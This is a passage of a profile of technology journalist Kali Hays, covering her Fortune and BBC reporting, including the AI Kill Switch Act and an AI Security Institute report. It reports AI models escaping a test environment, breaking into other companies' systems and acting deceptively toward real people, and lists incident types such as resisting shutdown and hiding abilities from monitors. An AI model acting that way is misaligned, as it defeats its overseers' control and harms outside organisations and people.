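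Amodei rebutted the claim that mathematics can't be dangerous, but he did not address a more practical reading of Andreessen's remark, that a government could restrict AI only by policing ordinary software and computer chips. He said current models were not smart or autonomous enough to be a serious threat, but he was concerned about AI agents, which he expected to be harder to control. Hays noted that Andreessen's firm had invested in OpenAI and xAI, and that Amodei's company, Anthropic, had backed a California bill to regulate AI, which the governor vetoed.

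On 3 December she published an exclusive, *Mark Zuckerberg publicly praises Meta's Llama AI, but also uses rival GPT-4* (Hays, 2024). She reported that Metamate, an internal tool that helps Meta's employees write code, used OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as Llama. Her sources, a current and a former employee who had used the tool, said it seemed to choose between the two models depending on the question, and one called it "at least as good as an intern". Meta declined to comment.

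The story was awkward for Zuckerberg, who had called Llama competitive with the most advanced models and predicted that it would lead the industry in 2025. Hays acknowledged that companies often use more than one model, but she went further than her sources when she wrote that Metamate "still needs" GPT-4 to answer every question well. The two employees knew which models the tool appeared to use, but they told her nothing that showed how well it would have worked with Llama alone.

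### How much of her work was about AI

The first two pages of Fortune's index of Hays's articles list 30 headlines, from 10 September 2024 to 6 January 2025. Of these, 17 name AI, an AI model or a company whose main business is AI, which gives a rough measure of her focus. One of the 17 is a doubtful case, a report on Alphabet's earnings that mentions its investment in AI.

Five of the other 13 are about Meta, three about X and one about Apple's earnings. The remaining four are about Block, the payments company run by Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey, or its music service Tidal. Hays was still following the companies on her old social media beat, but she now wrote about AI more often than about everything else combined.

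The rule is broad enough to include stories about OpenAI as a business, such as one about employees' horror at its new logo. Four of the 17 stories came from a single conference week in December. Fortune itself filed only ten of the 30 articles under "AI", including one about layoffs at Meta. But it gave each article just one label, and it filed the o1 and ByteDance stories under "Tech".

### Resignation

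Roush reported on 16 January 2025 that Hays had resigned. In a social media post, she wrote that scoops and original reporting were difficult and done "under immense pressure", and that tens of thousands fewer people were doing this work than when she started. In the passage he quoted, she did not give a reason for leaving or mention a new job.

Her byline appeared on 30 articles in the 17 weeks up to 6 January, nearly two a week. Some were quick reports on earnings or conference talks. Others relied on Meta employees who feared retribution, or OpenAI employees who feared breaking their agreements with the company.

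## BBC News, 2025 to 2026: AI incidents, regulation and the technology business

Roush reported that Hays resigned from Fortune in January 2025, and she joined BBC News some time after that. *Kali Hays*, an automatically compiled profile in an online directory of journalists, lists BBC stories she wrote from June to August 2026. The oldest is about a lawsuit that Australia's competition regulator filed against Amazon, so she had joined by June 2026 at the latest.

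The profile does not list her earlier employers, but the BBC's Kali Hays is probably the same person as the Fortune correspondent. She covers the same subjects, including Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies, and two technology reporters are unlikely to share the name. The profile gives her country as the United Kingdom, which may only reflect the location of the BBC's headquarters. Nearly all her BBC stories concern American companies, courts or politicians.

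Her readership is now much broader than it was in the trade press. The BBC's Indonesian, Turkish, Portuguese, French and Vietnamese services have carried her work. Her report that Donald Trump earned more than $1.4 billion from cryptocurrency in the first year of his second term ran in at least four languages. She has also covered a crackdown on illegal World Cup streams and Trump's threat to investigate the European Union for fining American technology companies.

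Of about a dozen separate stories in the profile, four have AI in the headline, compared with 17 of 30 at Fortune. Three months is a short period, though, and AI also matters in some of the other stories, such as her reports on SpaceX.

### Meta, SpaceX and spending on AI

In August 2026 Hays covered a trial in which about 30 US states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep children using them longer, despite knowing that this might harm their mental health. Summaries in the *Kali Hays* profile differ on the number of states (29 or 30) and on the damages the states want ("billions of dollars" or more than $1 trillion). The states also want Meta to verify parents, change its recommendation algorithms, remove likes and photo filters, and restrict autoplay and notifications.

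Meta denied that social media addiction exists, disputed how many of its users are under 13, and argued that privacy laws limit how well it can track ages. The privacy argument is a reasonable objection to parental verification, which requires a company to collect more information about families, but a weaker defence of likes and autoplay, which Meta could remove for everyone without knowing anyone's age. A court in New Mexico had already fined the company $942 million and ordered similar protections for minors.

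Hays also reported on Meta's Muse Image, an AI tool that let people generate pictures from public Instagram accounts. Meta launched it on 7 July and withdrew it three days later, after complaints from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the campaign group Privacy International. Al Arabiya English's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (2026) quotes the company as saying the feature had "missed the mark". Meta added that it had meant to give people control over whether the tool could use their public content.

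Meta had told Hays in 2024 that it trained its models on publicly available material. The company treated public posts as available for both training and Muse Image, but Muse Image users could generate a picture from a particular person's account. That is much easier to object to than training, which mixes one person's photographs with billions of others.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, sold shares to the public for the first time in June 2026. It had bought his AI company, xAI, and enthusiasm for AI helped drive up the share price. A month later Hays reported that many small investors who had bought during the surge were losing money, while institutions that had bought in the offering were still ahead. Analysts attributed the fall in the share price partly to a clearer view of where SpaceX currently earns its revenue.

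SpaceX's shares then fell to $132.62, below their June listing price, after its Starlink internet service cut prices in Memphis. Musk had meanwhile used SpaceX shares to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Morgan Stanley predicted a recovery. Hays pointed readers to the first earnings report, due in August, and to the end of the lock-up period, during which employees may not sell their shares.

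In July, when investors wanted to see returns on AI spending, she asked a similar question about the largest technology companies. Google and Meta were spending far more on AI than they earned from AI tools, and Meta's AI division had lost a lot of money. Investors responded better to Microsoft because its AI products were adding to revenue. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in AI but had strong businesses elsewhere to help offset the cost. Google could point to 950 million monthly users of its Gemini assistant, though that figure does not show how many pay.

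### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. Hays covered the bill in a story headlined "US lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue". OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for AI developers.

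The sponsors also had in mind the Commerce Department's shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, explained that the department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut the models down because they were so good at hacking. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the shutdown was temporary and came about a month before the OpenAI escape. Lieu and Moran wanted the government to have a power designed for such shutdowns.

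The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply only to very large developers. The computing power used to develop the AI system must be worth more than $100 million at market prices. The company must offer the system to others, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these thresholds every year.

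A company above the thresholds would have to keep the technical means to stop its system from running, cut off particular users or all users, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or returning to an earlier version. The company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

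The bill defines four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by a system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

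If such an incident occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would then check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

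A company that thought an order was mistaken would have to obey it while appealing. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. These rules suit an emergency, when a few days' delay could defeat the order's purpose, but they also mean that customers could lose a service for days because of an official's error.

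The bill might not have covered the two events that prompted it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI models escaped during a test. The government could argue that the test ended once the models reached another company's systems, since the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way.

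The bill is an even poorer fit for the Anthropic case. The Commerce Department acted because of what the models could do, but the bill would allow a shutdown order only after an incident, and the ability to hack is not one of the four kinds of incident. Lieu's office still presented the bill as a response to both events.

A further difficulty is that an order to a company could shut down its own servers but not copies of its model on other people's. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), in which Rep. Ted Lieu's office reproduces a CNBC report, quotes Lieu as calling this "a difficult problem" because people can change such a model however they want. He said the bill as written would not affect these models.

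Lieu denied that the bill would stifle innovation and compared it to crash testing for cars. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argued that developers with good controls would release products faster. Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Voters can support that in general without having a view on who should give the order or how a company should appeal.

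On the same day, six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The White House preferred a voluntary approach. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to let the government assess their models' hacking abilities, with access up to 30 days before a wider release.

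When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI. The bill went to committee and still had not passed on 6 August, when Lieu was urging Congress to finish it that year.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

By then OpenAI had said that its models had targeted three more companies, and on 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations, according to AFP's *How AI model used fake identities to target real people* (2026). Meta had disclosed a similar incident.

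On 4 August the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, published a report on its tests. Hays covered the institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted with unprecedented autonomy and deception, in some cases towards real people. The attempts failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Hays reported that both companies objected that the institute had removed or reduced the normal safeguards, so the results did not reflect ordinary use or the models that customers get. Their statements in AFP's report were more conciliatory. OpenAI called independent testing "essential", and Anthropic wanted a broader conversation about how to evaluate increasingly capable AI agents safely.

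The institute replied that testing on the open internet gives a more realistic picture of the risks from increasingly capable systems. This is a good point, because a test with every safeguard in place measures the model and its safeguards together, and a good result may hide what the model would do if the safeguards failed. A closed simulation also leaves out the real people whom a model might try to influence. But the companies are right that the institute's testing does not show how often a paying customer would encounter the behaviour.

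Realistic tests can involve outsiders without their consent. The institute said it had contained the incident within an hour, but admitted that the activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". That admission makes the result more important and the choice of an open network harder to defend. Anthropic's call for safer evaluation therefore deserves an answer, even though the company had an interest in drawing attention to the test rather than its model.

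### From insiders to public documents

Hays's best-known AI stories at Business Insider and Fortune relied on unnamed insiders. Her two main AI stories of 2026 cover a bill and a government institute's report, both public, and statements from officials and companies. The *Kali Hays* profile mentions no unnamed insiders in its summaries of the 2026 stories, but the summaries are short and could easily have left them out.

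The newer stories are easier to check. Anyone can read the bill's definition of an incident, whereas readers of the GPT-5 report had to trust two anonymous sources. But reporters rarely get exclusives from public documents. Reuters and Roll Call also covered the Kill Switch Act on the day it was introduced, and AFP covered the institute's report. In such cases, a BBC reporter can add a clear explanation and replies from the companies.

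Court cases can provide some of the information she used to get from insiders. In the Meta trial, the states cited internal research and employees' messages, material that a technology reporter would otherwise need a leak to see. Lawyers choose such evidence to win a case, as the Justice Department did with the testimony about Twitter, but the other side can challenge it in open court.

AI incidents are harder to investigate from public records. OpenAI gave the first public account of the Hugging Face break-in, and it had good reason to be careful about what it disclosed. The Kill Switch Act would give the government more information, but not necessarily the press. It would exempt the nonpublic information in companies' incident reports from federal and state freedom of information laws, so a reporter who wanted to read one would probably still need an insider.
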